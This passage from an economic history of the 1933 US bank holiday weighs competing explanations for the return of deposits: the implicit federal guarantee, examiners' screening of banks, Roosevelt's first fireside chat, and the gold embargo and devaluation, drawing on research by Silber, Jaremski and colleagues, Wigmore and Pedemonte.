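This ratio is called a t-statistic. Chance alone would produce a value at least this far from zero slightly less than one time in twenty, so the rise just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The t-statistics for three broader share indexes were higher, between 2.22 and 3.23.

The result for the Dow depends on the period used to measure normal volatility. In the ten months before the election, the daily standard deviation was 3.45 percent. Using that figure would reduce the t-statistic to 1.46, which is not significant. Silber had good reason to use the lower figure from after the election, because volatility had fallen by more than chance would explain. Prices also tend to vary less over days when a market is closed, so allowing eight full trading days probably understates how unusual the rise was.

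The test therefore gives fairly good evidence that investors thought their prospects had improved between 3 and 15 March, but it cannot show why. During those days Roosevelt closed the banks, restricted gold payments, signed the Act, spoke on the radio and oversaw the first reopenings. The *Chicago Tribune* credited the rise partly to a bill that would cut federal spending by $500 million. Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore, who attribute the recovery to the later fall of the dollar, dismiss the March rise altogether. Even if the Act caused the whole rise, shareholders might have welcomed the end of the closure without believing that the government had guaranteed deposits.

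### Deposit insurance by law

Roosevelt opposed a formal guarantee of deposits. According to *New Deal Economic Policies* (2021), he thought that without proper regulation, bankers would take unnecessary risks or act corruptly and leave the government responsible. He accepted deposit insurance once Congress had tied it to regulation. His opposition is consistent with Silber's account, because a president could oppose insuring banks permanently and still do whatever was necessary to keep the reopened ones from failing in March. It also helps explain why he never publicly called his policy a guarantee, and why depositors had to work out for themselves how much protection it gave them.

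Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in June 1933. Its insurance started the following January and did not cover earlier losses. Silber considers the unofficial guarantee of March better suited to stopping a run because it had no limit. With only $2,500 insured, a business with $50,000 in a bank would still have had reason to withdraw its money.

Formal deposit insurance cannot have been the main reason people returned their cash in March, or even by June. Currency in circulation had fallen below its 8 February level by 14 June, more than six months before the insurance started. Some depositors may have expected insurance, since members of Congress were calling for it in March, but nobody could yet rely on it.

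Deposit insurance better explains the calm that followed. Bank suspensions averaged 1,699 a year from 1930 to 1932 and only 45 a year from 1934 to 1940. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz called the insurance the most important structural change in banking to result from the 1933 panic. But some of the improvement must have had another cause, because many of the weakest banks had closed before insurance began.

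## The explanation from the screening of banks

Silber argues that the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks. If so, customers no longer needed to know which banks were sound. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021) argue in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision* that customers still cared which banks were sound, and brought their money back because officials had kept the bad ones shut.

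Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue that federal bank examiners had identified troubled banks throughout the crises of the early 1930s but could not close them. During the holiday every bank was already shut, so the examiners could keep a troubled bank closed by withholding its licence. Roosevelt's statement that the reopened banks were sound was easier to believe because people could see that other banks had failed to get permission to reopen. Conti-Brown and Vanatta think that neither the President's political skill nor the examiners' technical judgement would have worked alone. Friedman and Schwartz were more critical of the examiners, arguing that they valued banks' capital lower as bond prices fell and so contributed to later failures.

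Some evidence supports the claim that examiners knew about weak banks and let them carry on. In July 1932 a federal examiner wrote that the Bank of America in California would be in jeopardy if economic conditions and its management stayed as they were, and it was still in business in 1933. But supervisors had some power to act. In February, Awalt was ready to keep Detroit's two largest national banks shut on his own authority, although only after Henry Ford's threat had left him little choice.

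### Sorting the national banks

On 4 March, Ogden Mills and the officials helping him divided banks into three classes. Class A banks were liquid enough to reopen at once and pay everyone who asked. Class B banks needed help first, and Class C banks would reopen only after a reorganisation, if at all. In the early hours of 8 March, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners and asked each to sort all the national banks in his district into these classes by six that evening.

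The examiners had no time for new inspections, so they worked from their files. Because they inspected most of the 5,938 national banks twice a year, some of the reports were probably five or six months old, and conditions had changed a great deal since then.

Awalt first estimated that 2,200 national banks belonged in Class A, and by 9 March he had raised the estimate to 2,600. J. P. Dreibelbis, a lawyer who had come to Washington to help, spent the night of 8 March sticking coloured pins into a map to show where the banks were. Roosevelt thought the map was great, but Awalt thought the country would still be paralysed unless more banks could open.

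The emergency loans in the new Act let officials accept weaker banks. A bank could now open if it was not insolvent and had assets it could borrow against at its Reserve Bank. Officials expected to supply any missing capital later. This is how Awalt reached the figure of 5,300 he gave the Senate.

By 29 March the Treasury had licensed 4,766 national banks, according to Jaremski and colleagues. If Awalt's figure of 2,600 was right, at least 2,166 of these, or 45 percent, could not have paid all their depositors without the Act. A licence meant that officials thought a bank solvent and that its Reserve Bank would lend to it, but not that the bank itself had the money to survive a run. The screening is therefore hard to separate from the guarantee.

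A national bank needed four approvals to reopen. The chief examiner for its district, an assistant in the Comptroller's office, and Awalt each had to recommend reopening, and the Treasury had insisted that the bank's Reserve Bank agree as well.

Mills had suggested opening the Class A banks first and the Class B banks a little later, once the public had seen that the first group could pay. The three-day timetable Roosevelt announced on 10 March was instead based mainly on location, starting with the Reserve Bank cities and ending with country towns. Customers therefore knew that a New York bank still shut on 14 March had not reopened on schedule, but they could learn nothing from finding a country bank shut that day because it was not yet due to open.

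Awalt admits that when Roosevelt announced these dates, officials still did not know which banks would open. Even so, nearly 85 percent of the banks that fully reopened in March did so within the first week. Conservators took over the national banks that had not reopened by 16 March.

### The argument over the Bank of America

A. P. Giannini's Bank of America had more than $600 million in deposits, and many of its assets would have been slow to sell. It was an exception to the rule against new inspections, because examiners had finished a new report on it. The report did not show that the bank was insolvent, and Awalt was determined to open it. But he would not take the risk unless the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco agreed to use all its available cash to support Bank of America.

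Governor Calkins, the head of that Reserve Bank, refused. Awalt and Treasury Secretary Woodin first telephoned him at about six in the evening, Washington time, and he held out until about two in the morning. Two senators from California, William McAdoo and Hiram Johnson, waited outside, but Awalt and Woodin would not promise them anything.

Marquis James's history of the Bank of America later claimed that the bank would not have opened without the intervention of the Hearst interests. Awalt thought this was absolutely wrong and said he knew of no bank that opened because of political pressure. He was defending his own decision, but even his account does not suggest that soundness was all that mattered. He also feared that closing the bank would be disastrous for the economy from Chicago westward, and he thought that if it could not open, neither should banks such as the Continental in Chicago.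 The Treasury Secretary spent eight hours on the telephone over the Bank of America, which he probably would not have done for a small country bank with assets of the same quality.

### State banks and restricted reopenings

State authorities handled the state banks outside the Federal Reserve System. Awalt says many officials thought this was a mistake but knew too little about these banks to sort them in the time they had.

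About half the states allowed banks to reopen under restrictions, and many passed laws to do so. These banks could usually take new deposits and pay them out freely, but the state limited their lending and their customers' access to old deposits. In Massachusetts, customers could at first withdraw only $10, and only for food, fuel and medicine. Roosevelt did not mention restricted reopenings when he explained his plan to the public.

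The results on 29 March varied widely between Reserve Bank districts, as these percentages from Jaremski and colleagues' counts show.

| Reserve Bank district | National banks fully open | State nonmember banks fully open | State nonmember banks open under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 60 percent | 38 percent | 38 percent |
| Minneapolis | 86 percent | 56 percent | 14 percent |
| Richmond | 71 percent | 73 percent | 11 percent |
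| Dallas | 94 percent | 90 percent | 7 percent |
| All twelve districts | 81 percent | 64 percent | 19 percent |

Wisconsin, Vermont and Iowa fully reopened fewer than 35 percent of their banks in March, while Rhode Island and Wyoming reopened more than 95 percent. Some of this gap must reflect real differences in the banks' condition. But some states were probably stricter than others, so a licence did not indicate quite the same level of soundness everywhere.

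Jaremski and colleagues give two totals for restricted reopenings, 2,182 and 1,685. The higher total comes from a count of 18,268 banks, and the lower one from a sample of 16,790 that leaves out private banks, mutual savings banks (owned by their depositors) and a few other kinds. This difference in coverage probably explains the gap. The number of banks not open at all is almost the same in both, 3,320 in one and 3,312 in the other, so nearly all the extra banks in the larger count were open in some form. The lower total is the better one to use for ordinary commercial banks.

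### Whether a week was long enough

The journalist Frederick Lewis Allen objected that nobody could reliably sort 18,000 banks in a week, and some of the officials involved agreed. Jesse Jones, who later headed the RFC, wrote that mistakes were inevitable and that "a great many unsound banks" reopened. Asset prices had fallen so far, he added, that one man's guess about the value of a bank's loans was as good or bad as another's. Jaremski and colleagues found that some banks closed again only a few weeks after reopening.

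Awalt foresaw the problem. On 11 March Roosevelt read him a draft of his radio address, which promised that only sound banks would open. Awalt said there might be some exceptions because of the hurry. Roosevelt replied firmly that they were going to open only sound banks, and Awalt said no more.

If the sorting was this unreliable, something else may have calmed depositors. In *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run*, Wigmore (1987) attributes both the closure and the calm that followed mainly to international causes.

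One reply, suggested by Conti-Brown and Vanatta's argument, is that the sorting began long before that week. Examiners had been watching the national banks for years, and in March they only had to turn what they already knew into a list. This is convincing for national banks but weaker for state banks, which faced fewer requirements and less frequent examinations.

Another reply is that even careless sorting can lower the risk a good deal. Suppose 30 of 100 banks are unsound and depositors cannot tell which. Officials then license 70 banks, 10 of which are unsound.

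| | Sound | Unsound | Chance that a bank is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 banks | 70 | 30 | 30 percent |
| The 70 licensed banks | 60 | 10 | 14 percent |
| The 30 banks left shut | 10 | 20 | 67 percent |

The officials have made 20 mistakes in 100 decisions, yet a customer of a licensed bank now faces less than half the original risk. A one-in-seven chance that the bank is unsound would still frighten anyone with their life savings in it. For screening this poor to end a panic, either depositors had to think it was better than it was, or somebody had to guarantee the unsound banks that passed.

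In the same example, depositors would also be right to distrust the banks left shut, even though 10 of them are sound. These 10 would suffer stigma, a lasting distrust caused by how officials treated them. Roosevelt tried to prevent this by telling the public that banks opening later were just as safe as those opening first.

### What predicted a licence

Earlier studies of the holiday, including those by Silber, by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, and by Dighe (*Saving Private Capitalism*), relied mainly on narrative accounts. To test the effects of screening, Jaremski and colleagues collected balance sheets from June 1932 and June 1933 for almost every commercial bank. The balance sheets came from a published bankers' directory, and the reopening dates came from weekly lists in the Federal Reserve's internal records. Of the 16,790 banks in business on 6 March, 11,793 had fully reopened by the end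 of the month.

They first estimated how each characteristic of a bank changed its chance of fully reopening in March, compared with other banks in the same state. Converted into round numbers, their main results are:

| Difference between two otherwise similar banks | Difference in the chance of fully reopening in March |
|---|---|
| Ratio of cash to deposits higher by 10 percentage points | About 10 percentage points higher |
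| Twice the assets | About 5 points higher |
| A national bank, not a state nonmember bank | About 5 points higher |
| Ratio of capital to assets higher by 10 percentage points | About 4 points higher |
| Ratio of loans to assets higher by 10 percentage points | About 1 point lower |

Cash here includes money the bank held at other banks. These differences are what one would expect if officials were trying to pick banks that could survive withdrawals, so the sorting was not arbitrary.

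The decisions were not very predictable either. Jaremski and colleagues' full model, which used all the information they had, correctly classified 77.4 percent of the decisions. Guessing that every bank would reopen would have been right 69 percent of the time, so the model eliminates only about a quarter of the mistakes that guess would make.

Some of the remaining errors may be the officials' and some the model's. The balance sheets were nine months old by March 1933, and they contained nothing about the quality of a bank's loans or managers. Every version of the model predicted that the Harriman National Bank in New York would reopen early, because it had looked large and liquid in 1932. Officials kept it shut, evidently because they knew something that the published figures did not show, and in 1934 a court convicted its president of bank fraud.

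Politics may have played a small part. National banks were less likely to reopen in March in counties where Roosevelt had won a larger share of the 1932 vote. His vote share had no clear relationship with reopening among state nonmember banks, which Washington did not license. Jaremski and colleagues suggest that officials may have been trying to win over places that did not already support Roosevelt strongly. This is possible, but it would be surprising if anyone had consulted election results that week, and some other difference between the counties could explain the pattern.

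### Where depositors put their money

Jaremski and colleagues then compared banks that fully reopened in March with those that reopened fully between April and early July. By the summer, the early banks had about 15 percent more assets than one would expect from the later banks' experience. They had also reduced their cash and capital more, as a bank can when it no longer fears a run. Much of the extra money was probably cash that people had kept at home, since depositors could not move money out of a bank that was still closed.

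A bank's reopening date mattered more than its published condition. Among banks that reopened late, those with more capital in 1932 kept noticeably more of their deposits, but capital made little difference among banks that reopened early. Even the late banks that had looked safest in 1932 did worse than the early banks that had looked riskiest. This is good evidence that many depositors relied on the officials' decision, as the screening explanation requires.

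To test whether the early banks grew more only because they had more weeks to take deposits, Jaremski and colleagues look at state nonmember banks that reopened under restrictions in March, most of which could also take new deposits. Compared with banks that stayed completely shut until at least April, the restricted banks' assets grew by an extra 5 percent, while those of fully reopened banks grew by an extra 16.6 percent. So depositors did not give their money to just any bank that would accept it. The comparison is not perfect, because people whose old savings were frozen in a restricted bank had a good reason not to add to them, whatever the restriction suggested about the bank's health.

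It is also possible that depositors and examiners both knew which banks were bad. Jaremski and colleagues think few depositors knew more than the published figures, which was probably true in large cities. But more than half the banks in their sample were the only one in town, and many of their customers would have known the banker and some of the borrowers.

The gap lasted for years. Among national banks that survived from 1928 to 1940, those that reopened in March had 6.6 percent more assets than those that reopened later in 1932 and 39.6 percent more in 1933, and they were still well ahead in 1940. Jaremski and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting stigma and against the guarantee explanation. But some of the late banks really were weaker, which could also have held them back. By 1940 the late banks with plenty of cash and capital in 1932 had partly caught up, which suggests that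 the stigma faded for the stronger ones.

Research on the publication of bank balance sheets complicates the screening explanation. In 1933 some authorities stopped publishing the balance sheets of state banks. Faculti's *Information Management in Times of Crisis* reports that these banks lost fewer deposits than national banks, and that the difference disappeared after federal deposit insurance began in 1934. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also reports that withholding balance sheets in a crisis raised deposits. If depositors were calmer when they knew less about individual banks, the release of information cannot by itself explain why they came back in March. These findings are compatible with the screening explanation if depositors wanted a simple official verdict and found detailed figures alarming.

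### Effects on local recovery

The screening also moved money between places, because a larger share of banks reopened in some counties than in others. A county where the share of banks fully reopened in March was 10 percentage points higher had about 6 percent more in deposits that summer and still had almost 2 percent more in 1941. The effect had disappeared by 1960.

Jaremski and colleagues found no sign that the share of a county's banks that were fully open affected how fast it recovered from the Depression. They looked at retail sales, wholesale sales, manufacturing output and the number of people filing tax returns, who were then mostly well-off. The result for retail sales is fairly precise. If a county had 10 percentage points more of its banks fully open, its sales growth between 1933 and 1935 could have differed by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. For manufacturing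 the range is about six times as wide, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

Restricted reopenings may have done some harm. Retail sales grew about 0.6 percentage points less in counties where an additional 10 percentage points of banks were open under restrictions rather than shut.

Jaremski and colleagues think government lending explains why the closures did so little damage. The RFC and the Reserve Banks shared the risk of business loans with local banks and sometimes lent to firms directly. The researchers conclude that officials in later crises have worried too much about stigma. In 2008, for example, the leaders of the federal response argued that a rescue had to cover every bank so that the weaker ones would not be stigmatized. The 1933 evidence suggests that officials can treat banks differently without slowing a recovery, but only if other lenders are available to the firms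 whose banks stay shut.

### The banks that stayed closed

On 12 April, 4,215 banks still had no licence. They held nearly $4 billion in deposits, more than twice the $1.78 billion in cash that the public had withdrawn during the panic. Screening helped depositors in the licensed banks partly at the expense of depositors in the others, who had to wait for their money and might not get all of it back.

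Many of the closed banks were slow to reopen. In late June, 987 national banks, 117 state member banks and 2,016 other state banks still had no full licence, according to Jaremski and colleagues. They estimate that around 4,000 banks eventually either closed permanently or needed substantial new capital to reopen. The Comptroller's office doubled in size to handle the work.

How much depositors recovered depended on the value of their bank's assets and on whether anyone would lend against those assets. In his outline of 4 March, Mills had already warned that some banks might have to scale down their deposits, meaning customers would give up part of what the bank owed them.

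Depositors in Detroit did better than they might have expected in February. Awalt recalled that one of his office's first tasks was to set up a new bank there, which paid out a large percentage of the frozen deposits with help from the RFC. On 24 February, Henry and Edsel Ford had offered to provide all the capital for two new banks if they could choose the officers and directors, but both Detroit banking groups refused. The Manufacturers National Bank of Detroit opened under the Fords' control in August.

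## The explanation from Roosevelt's radio address

On the evening of Sunday 12 March, hours before the first banks reopened, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio. Few depositors had read the Emergency Banking Act, and none could inspect the Treasury's files on their bank. The best-known explanation of the bank holiday's success is that he persuaded people not to withdraw their money. Conti-Brown and Vanatta call this the conventional narrative and criticize it for leaving out almost everything officials did while the banks were shut.

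### The broadcast and its audience

Arthur Ballantine of the Treasury wrote the first draft of the radio address, and Raymond Moley also worked on the text. It is unclear how much of the final wording was Roosevelt's own.

Newspapers and radio stations announced the talk beforehand, and all the major networks carried it at 10 p.m. Eastern Time, according to *Celebrating the First Fireside Chat* (Harris, 2021). Silber says the talk lasted fifteen minutes, but the recording that accompanies *FDR* (Smith, 2014) lasts thirteen, including the announcer's introduction. Roosevelt spoke about 30 percent fewer words a minute in these talks than was common on the radio, according to *Feeling Political Through the Radio* (Amico, 2022).

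There is no reliable count of the audience, but later figures in Amico's chapter allow a rough estimate. On 9 December 1941, two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, 79 percent of Americans heard Roosevelt speak. About 90 percent of households had a radio then, compared with only 60 percent in 1933. If people with radios had been as likely to listen in March 1933, the audience would have been 60 × 79 ÷ 90, or about 53 percent of the population, some 65 million people. This is probably close to the maximum, since few broadcasts can have drawn as many listeners as the one after Pearl Harbor.

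Radio ownership also varied greatly by region. In the 1930 census, 62.5 percent of households in New Jersey had a radio, compared with only 5.3 percent in Mississippi (Pedemonte, 2020, *Fireside Chats*). People who missed the talk could read the text in newspapers the next morning.

### What Roosevelt told his listeners

In *First Fireside Chat*, Roosevelt (1933) began by describing how banks work. They invest most of their deposits, he said, so even the soundest banks ran short when too many people wanted cash at once. This let him explain the run without telling listeners that their bank was bad or that they had been foolish.

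He then described what the government had done so far, including the new Act and the exceptions for food and wages, and said the closure was giving officials time to supply currency.

Roosevelt then explained why the banks would not all open together. The government did not want another epidemic of failures, and the banks needed time to apply for loans and get cash. He repeated the timetable announced on 10 March, which began on Monday with the cities that had Federal Reserve Banks. People whose bank stayed shut that day might have taken this as a bad sign and planned to withdraw everything as soon as the bank opened. He told them they had no reason to think their bank would stay closed, and that a bank opening later was in exactly the same position as one opening first.

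Roosevelt expected a few frightened people to start withdrawing again. He said the banks would meet every need except "the hysterical demands of hoarders", and that hoarding had become very unfashionable during the past week. He told listeners that their money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress.

Near the end of the address, Roosevelt acknowledged that some banks would have to reorganise before they could open, others might never open, and some people would lose money. He said the problem was as much his listeners' as his own, and asked them to have faith, ignore rumours and guesses, and support the new arrangements.

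Roosevelt's opening sentence addressed two audiences, the few who understood banking and the many who used banks. Most of the talk was for the second group, whom he assured that money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. Towards the end, he returned to the promise of cash for the first group and outlined the Act's provisions on Reserve Bank loans, emergency currency and bank capital. He also told them that nothing in the plan was radical and that most bankers had been neither incompetent nor dishonest.

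Standard advice on speaking to the public in an emergency is to say what is known, what is not known, what will happen next and what people can do. Roosevelt explained what would happen next very well, giving dates and telling people in advance how to interpret a delay. He was also clear about what he wanted from them, which was mostly patience, but he did not tell them how to find out whether their own bank had a licence. He was weakest on what was not known. He admitted that some banks would stay shut and that the timetable depended on how fast officials could work, but he did not admit that officials were still deciding which banks to open.

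### Whether the address changed what people did

The day after the address, the *Christian Science Monitor* called it quite possibly the most remarkable any president had made, and the humorist Will Rogers said that Roosevelt had made everyone understand banking, "even the bankers." In May, Time described the broadcast as a historic success, and Roosevelt told the country that it had done much to restore confidence (Roosevelt (1933), in *Fireside Chat "Outlining the New Deal Program"*). The *Monitor* could judge only the speech itself, since it went to press before anyone could know how depositors would behave. By May the reopening had clearly worked, which made it easy to credit the speech.

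Letters to the White House are better evidence, because a few describe people changing their plans. Frank Cregg, a judge in Syracuse, New York, listened with several neighbours, some of whom were frantic and hoped to withdraw their life savings. He wrote that afterwards they said they would leave their money where it was. Viola Hazelberger, a high school student in Minneapolis, had decided to take her money out as soon as the banks reopened. She wrote that Roosevelt's remark about the mattress had changed her mind. History Matters' *You have a marvelous radio voice, distinct and clear* reprints both letters.

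It also reprints two that are less flattering. Virginia Miller of Sierra Madre, California, admired the talk but reported that many of her acquaintances had missed it because it was only seven in the evening there, and they were coming home from a Sunday outing or leaving for church or entertainment. Eugene Krell of St. Louis agreed that the banks would now be stable but asked, "Then what?" He wanted to know what banker would dare lend to a business.

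APM Reports (2014) says that Roosevelt received more than 8,000 letters a day, compared with 800 for Hoover, and that a single talk could bring in 450,000 letters, cards and telegrams. But people who write to a president after a speech are more likely than others to have been moved by it. Most of the letters that historians quote come from a collection published by Lawrence and Cornelia Levine, who chose them as representative of public attitudes at the time, but this does not remove the bias. Still, some of the writers were unlikely admirers. Mary Woodruff, who described herself as a political opponent from a staunchly Republican part of Pennsylvania, told Roosevelt that he had "put some backbone in the people."

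Cregg and Hazelberger describe people deciding not to withdraw money, but neither mentions anyone returning hoarded cash to a bank. Returning cash takes more confidence, and it is what made March 1933 unusual. The timing also does not show whether the address brought the money back. Crowds came to deposit money the morning after the broadcast, but newspapers had been reporting a possible guarantee since Saturday. By Wednesday 15 March only 15 percent of the hoarded currency had come back, and most of the rest returned over the following weeks. Some of that delay was unavoidable because many banks were still shut, but it also gave people time to see that the reopened banks could pay.

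*FDR's first fireside chat* (Kiewe, 2007) is a book about the address, with a chapter on the citizens' letters. In Amico's summary, Kiewe thinks Roosevelt created confidence mainly by seeming simple and clear. Elvin Lim questions whether plain language explains the success of the fireside chats, and David Ryfe argues that the chats led listeners to think about their own place in society as a whole. A close reading can show how a speech might persuade people, but measuring how many it persuaded would require comparing people who heard it with similar people who did not.

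Pedemonte made a comparison of this kind for a later broadcast. On 28 April 1935 Roosevelt spoke about a large programme of public jobs and the planned Social Security Act, which would bring in pensions and unemployment insurance. Pedemonte used the share of households with a radio in 1930 to measure how exposed each of about 260 cities was to the speech. His measure of behaviour was weekly bank debits, the money leaving bank accounts, which rose and fell with department store sales. He then asked whether debits grew more in cities with more radios, comparing the month before the speech with the month after:

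change in log debits = β × radio share + differences between states and between Federal Reserve districts

His estimates of β ranged from 0.18 to 0.23. A city with 15 percentage points more radio ownership (one standard deviation) therefore had about 3 percent more debits after the speech than it would otherwise have had. Before the speech, debits had not been growing faster in cities with more radios. The result hardly changed when Pedemonte controlled for newspaper circulation, home ownership, unemployment or the share of older people. Richer places had more radios, so he also used woodland, which weakens radio signals, to predict radio ownership. This gave a larger but less precise estimate. *Fireside Chats* (Pedemonte 2024), the published version, reports the same main finding.

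Pedemonte says his data cannot test the effect of the March 1933 address because there are no figures for bank debits while the banks were closed. The response he found in 1935 also differs from the one Roosevelt needed in 1933, which was for people to put money back in the banks. Roosevelt's listeners in 1935 spent more and, in the yearly state figures, kept less in the bank.

The study does make it more plausible that the address of 12 March 1933 changed what people did, even though much of its content had already been in the papers. The 1935 speech seems to have changed behaviour, although the *New York Times* said it contained nothing new for a careful newspaper reader. But Pedemonte found no effect from the two talks of 1934, in which Roosevelt mostly defended existing policies. He concludes that the announcement of new policy mattered, and not just hearing the President. If the same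 was true in 1933, the address worked by telling millions of people about the Act and the licences, and would have achieved much less without the Act.

### Which of his claims were true

| What Roosevelt said | How well it stood up on 12 March |
|---|---|
| Banks keep only a small part of deposits in cash | True |
| Reopened banks could get currency against good assets | True in law, but each Reserve Bank still had to agree to lend |
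| Scarcely a bank was open by the afternoon of 3 March | False: New York and Chicago banks did business that Friday, and their governors closed them overnight |
| The Treasury had examined the banks opening on Monday and found them all right | Generous: examiners had sorted nearly all of them from old files |
| A bank opening later had exactly the same status | True of its licence, but doubtful for a bank that missed its scheduled day |
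| Money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress | Doubtful, unless the government covered the losses of bad banks |
| Nobody needed to worry about state banks outside the Federal Reserve System | Unjustified |

The mistake about 3 March made the President's closure look more inevitable than it was, but it could not have cost depositors anything. The claim about later openings fairly described the timetable, although depositors later penalised banks that reopened late.

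In his February letter to Hoover, Roosevelt wrote that very few financial institutions could repay their depositors in full at current values. He was much more optimistic on the radio, where he said that every good bank had plenty of security to borrow against. Both statements could be true if most banks were illiquid but not insolvent. But nobody knew what their loans would eventually be worth, and the radio claim was hard to disprove because it covered only "good" banks.

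Roosevelt also knew that some unsound banks might open. Awalt had warned him the day before, after hearing a draft of the address that promised only sound banks would open. In the delivered address, Roosevelt did not quite promise this, but spoke of banks that officials had "already found to be sound". Someone may have softened the sentence, or Awalt may have misremembered the draft. Either way, listeners probably understood Roosevelt to be promising that only sound banks would open.

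Roosevelt's remark about the mattress is still defensible. If a bank was only short of cash, the remark helped make it safe, since the bank would survive if depositors believed him and left their money in it. If a bank was insolvent, its deposits were safe only if someone else covered the losses, which Roosevelt had already tried to arrange through his promise to the Reserve Banks. Depositors could not have enforced that promise in court, but a public warning that some of the licensed banks were probably bad might have restarted the run on all of them.

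Roosevelt's statements about state banks are harder to defend. Awalt recalled that on 4 March officials had "no positive knowledge" of these banks' condition, and they learned little more that week. Roosevelt said that state banks "can and will" get help from member banks and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, but member banks were free to refuse. He also said, truthfully, that the Treasury had asked the states to open their good banks on the same schedule, and he could have said only that. He presumably feared that any doubt would start a run on thousands of small banks, many of them sound. But he told state bank customers not to worry even though they had less protection than national bank customers.

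## The explanation from gold and devaluation

Even a depositor who trusted his bank could lose money if the dollar fell in value. In *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, Wigmore (1987) argues that fear of a cheaper dollar forced New York's banks to close, and that calm returned mainly because Roosevelt stopped gold payments and later devalued. He did not think gold was the only cause, but he thought other historians had neglected it.

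### The run on the dollar

At the official price, $20.67 bought an ounce of gold. If the government raised the price to $35, as it eventually did, someone who had bought an ounce beforehand could sell it for a 69 percent gain, while someone who had left the money in a bank would still have $20.67. If the price stayed the same, the buyer could change the gold back into dollars and would have lost only a little interest. Even a one-in-ten chance of a devaluation that large therefore gave the buyer an expected gain of about 7 percent.

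By February 1933 many people in finance thought devaluation was a real possibility. In January Roosevelt had held well-publicized meetings with advocates of devaluation, and had told a representative of the publisher William Randolph Hearst that he might have to reduce "the amount of gold in the dollar." On 19 February Senator Carter Glass refused to become Treasury Secretary because Roosevelt would not promise to maintain the dollar's value, and insiders knew this was the reason. On 3 March a pound cost $3.47, up from $3.28 in December. Pounds for later delivery cost $3.54 because traders expected the dollar to keep falling.

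Wigmore found daily figures for gold in the archives of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

| Date (1933) | New York Reserve Bank's gold reserves | Gold earmarked there for other owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $965 million | $97 million |
| 1 March | $711 million | $298 million |
| 4 March | $381 million | $391 million |
| 7 March | $417 million | $391 million |
| 8 March | $698 million | Not available |
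| 31 March | $891 million | $371 million |

By 4 March the New York Reserve Bank had lost 61 percent of its gold, while the whole Federal Reserve System had lost only 18 percent by 8 March, according to its weekly figures. Foreigners still had more than $600 million in New York City's banks. On 3 March the Reserve Bank's directors resolved to act on their own and stop paying out gold if they could get neither a new law nor a bank holiday.

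New York's commercial banks were in less trouble than the New York Reserve Bank. Wigmore calculates that the Clearing House banks had $5.7 billion in liquid assets against $5.8 billion in demand deposits and Federal Reserve loans, although $1.3 billion of those assets were loans that might have been hard to collect in a panic. Selgin, in his Cato Institute account, agrees that the run threatened the Reserve Bank more than most commercial banks. He quotes Robert Lynn Fuller's view that the Reserve Bank's officials were reacting partly to what they expected European central bankers to do next.

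However, much of the gold that New York lost went to other Reserve Banks rather than abroad or into hoards. The *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) explains that banks in the interior caused this shift by withdrawing more than $750 million from New York banks. These withdrawals were part of the domestic panic that had spread from Michigan.

The System as a whole lost about $571 million of gold. Over roughly the same weeks, the gold earmarked in New York, probably mostly for foreign central banks, rose by $294 million. American holdings of gold coin and gold certificates (paper money redeemable in gold) rose by about $315 million. Foreigners and American hoarders therefore each seem to have taken about half of the gold the System lost.

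Gold made up only $300 million of the $1.63 billion in currency that Americans demanded between 15 February and 4 March. Devaluation would have reduced the value of Federal Reserve notes as much as that of deposits, so people who withdrew notes were probably worried about their bank. Wigmore's explanation accounts well for the timing of New York's closure, but much less well for the panic elsewhere.

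### Why the other Reserve Banks did not help

On 4 March the twelve Reserve Banks together still had $416 million more in reserves than the law required. Other Reserve Banks had helped New York earlier by buying some of its government securities, but on 3 March the Chicago Reserve Bank refused to buy or lend against another $100 million of them. Walter Wyatt, the Board's general counsel, later recalled that some Chicago banks had threatened to withdraw all their deposits in gold the next morning if the gold went to New York. Much like frightened depositors, Chicago's officials would have been safer if everyone stayed calm, but they could not count on it.

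The Board had the power to make one Reserve Bank lend to another. It declined to use that power on 4 March and used it only on 7 March, when every bank in the country was shut, to make five Reserve Banks lend New York $245 million.

Earlier cooperation would probably have gained only a few days. The public demanded more than $815 million in currency in the first three days of March. Backing that many notes at 40 cents on the dollar took at least $326 million in gold. At that rate, the System's spare $416 million in gold would have lasted less than four more days, even if nobody had asked for gold itself. A few days might still have mattered, since Roosevelt was about to take office and could call Congress into session.

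### From the embargo to the Gold Reserve Act

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 6 March 1933 | Roosevelt's proclamation forbids banks to pay out or export gold |
| 8 March | The Federal Reserve Board asks the Reserve Banks for lists of people who have withdrawn gold and not returned it |
| 9 March | The Emergency Banking Act lets the Treasury Secretary call in privately held gold |
| 10 March | Roosevelt bans gold exports without a Treasury licence |
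| 5 April | Roosevelt orders people to hand in their gold by 1 May |
| 18–20 April | The dollar starts to float, and Roosevelt tightens the ban on exports |
| 12 May | The Thomas Amendment, part of a farm law, authorises devaluation |
| 5 June | Congress cancels gold clauses in contracts |
| 30–31 January 1934 | Congress's Gold Reserve Act becomes law, and Roosevelt sets the price of gold at $35 |
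| 18 February 1935 | The Supreme Court rules on the gold clauses |

The Federal Reserve Board asked for the names of everyone who had withdrawn gold coin or certificates since 1 February. It first gave them until 13 March to return the gold, then extended the deadline to 27 March. Many people took the lists as a threat to publish their names.

The order of 5 April went further, applying to long-time owners of gold as well as recent hoarders. Each person could keep up to $100 in gold coin and certificates, plus rare coins. A week before the deadline, the Treasury Department's *Statement by Secretary Woodin* (1933) reminded the public that anyone who disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine, ten years in prison or both. The government paid for the gold in ordinary dollars at the old price. A family that handed in ten ounces received $206.70 for gold that would be worth $350 at the official price nine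 months later. People who refused to comply had no legal right to this gain. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Information from the Secretary of the Treasury Relative to Names and Addresses* (1934), the January 1934 proclamation did not change the Treasury's payment instructions for gold still coming in.

Many bonds and mortgages had a gold clause, a promise to repay in gold coin or its equivalent, which protected lenders against devaluation. With gold at $35 an ounce, someone who had borrowed $1,000 under such a clause would have owed $1,693. Congress therefore let debtors repay the original number of dollars.

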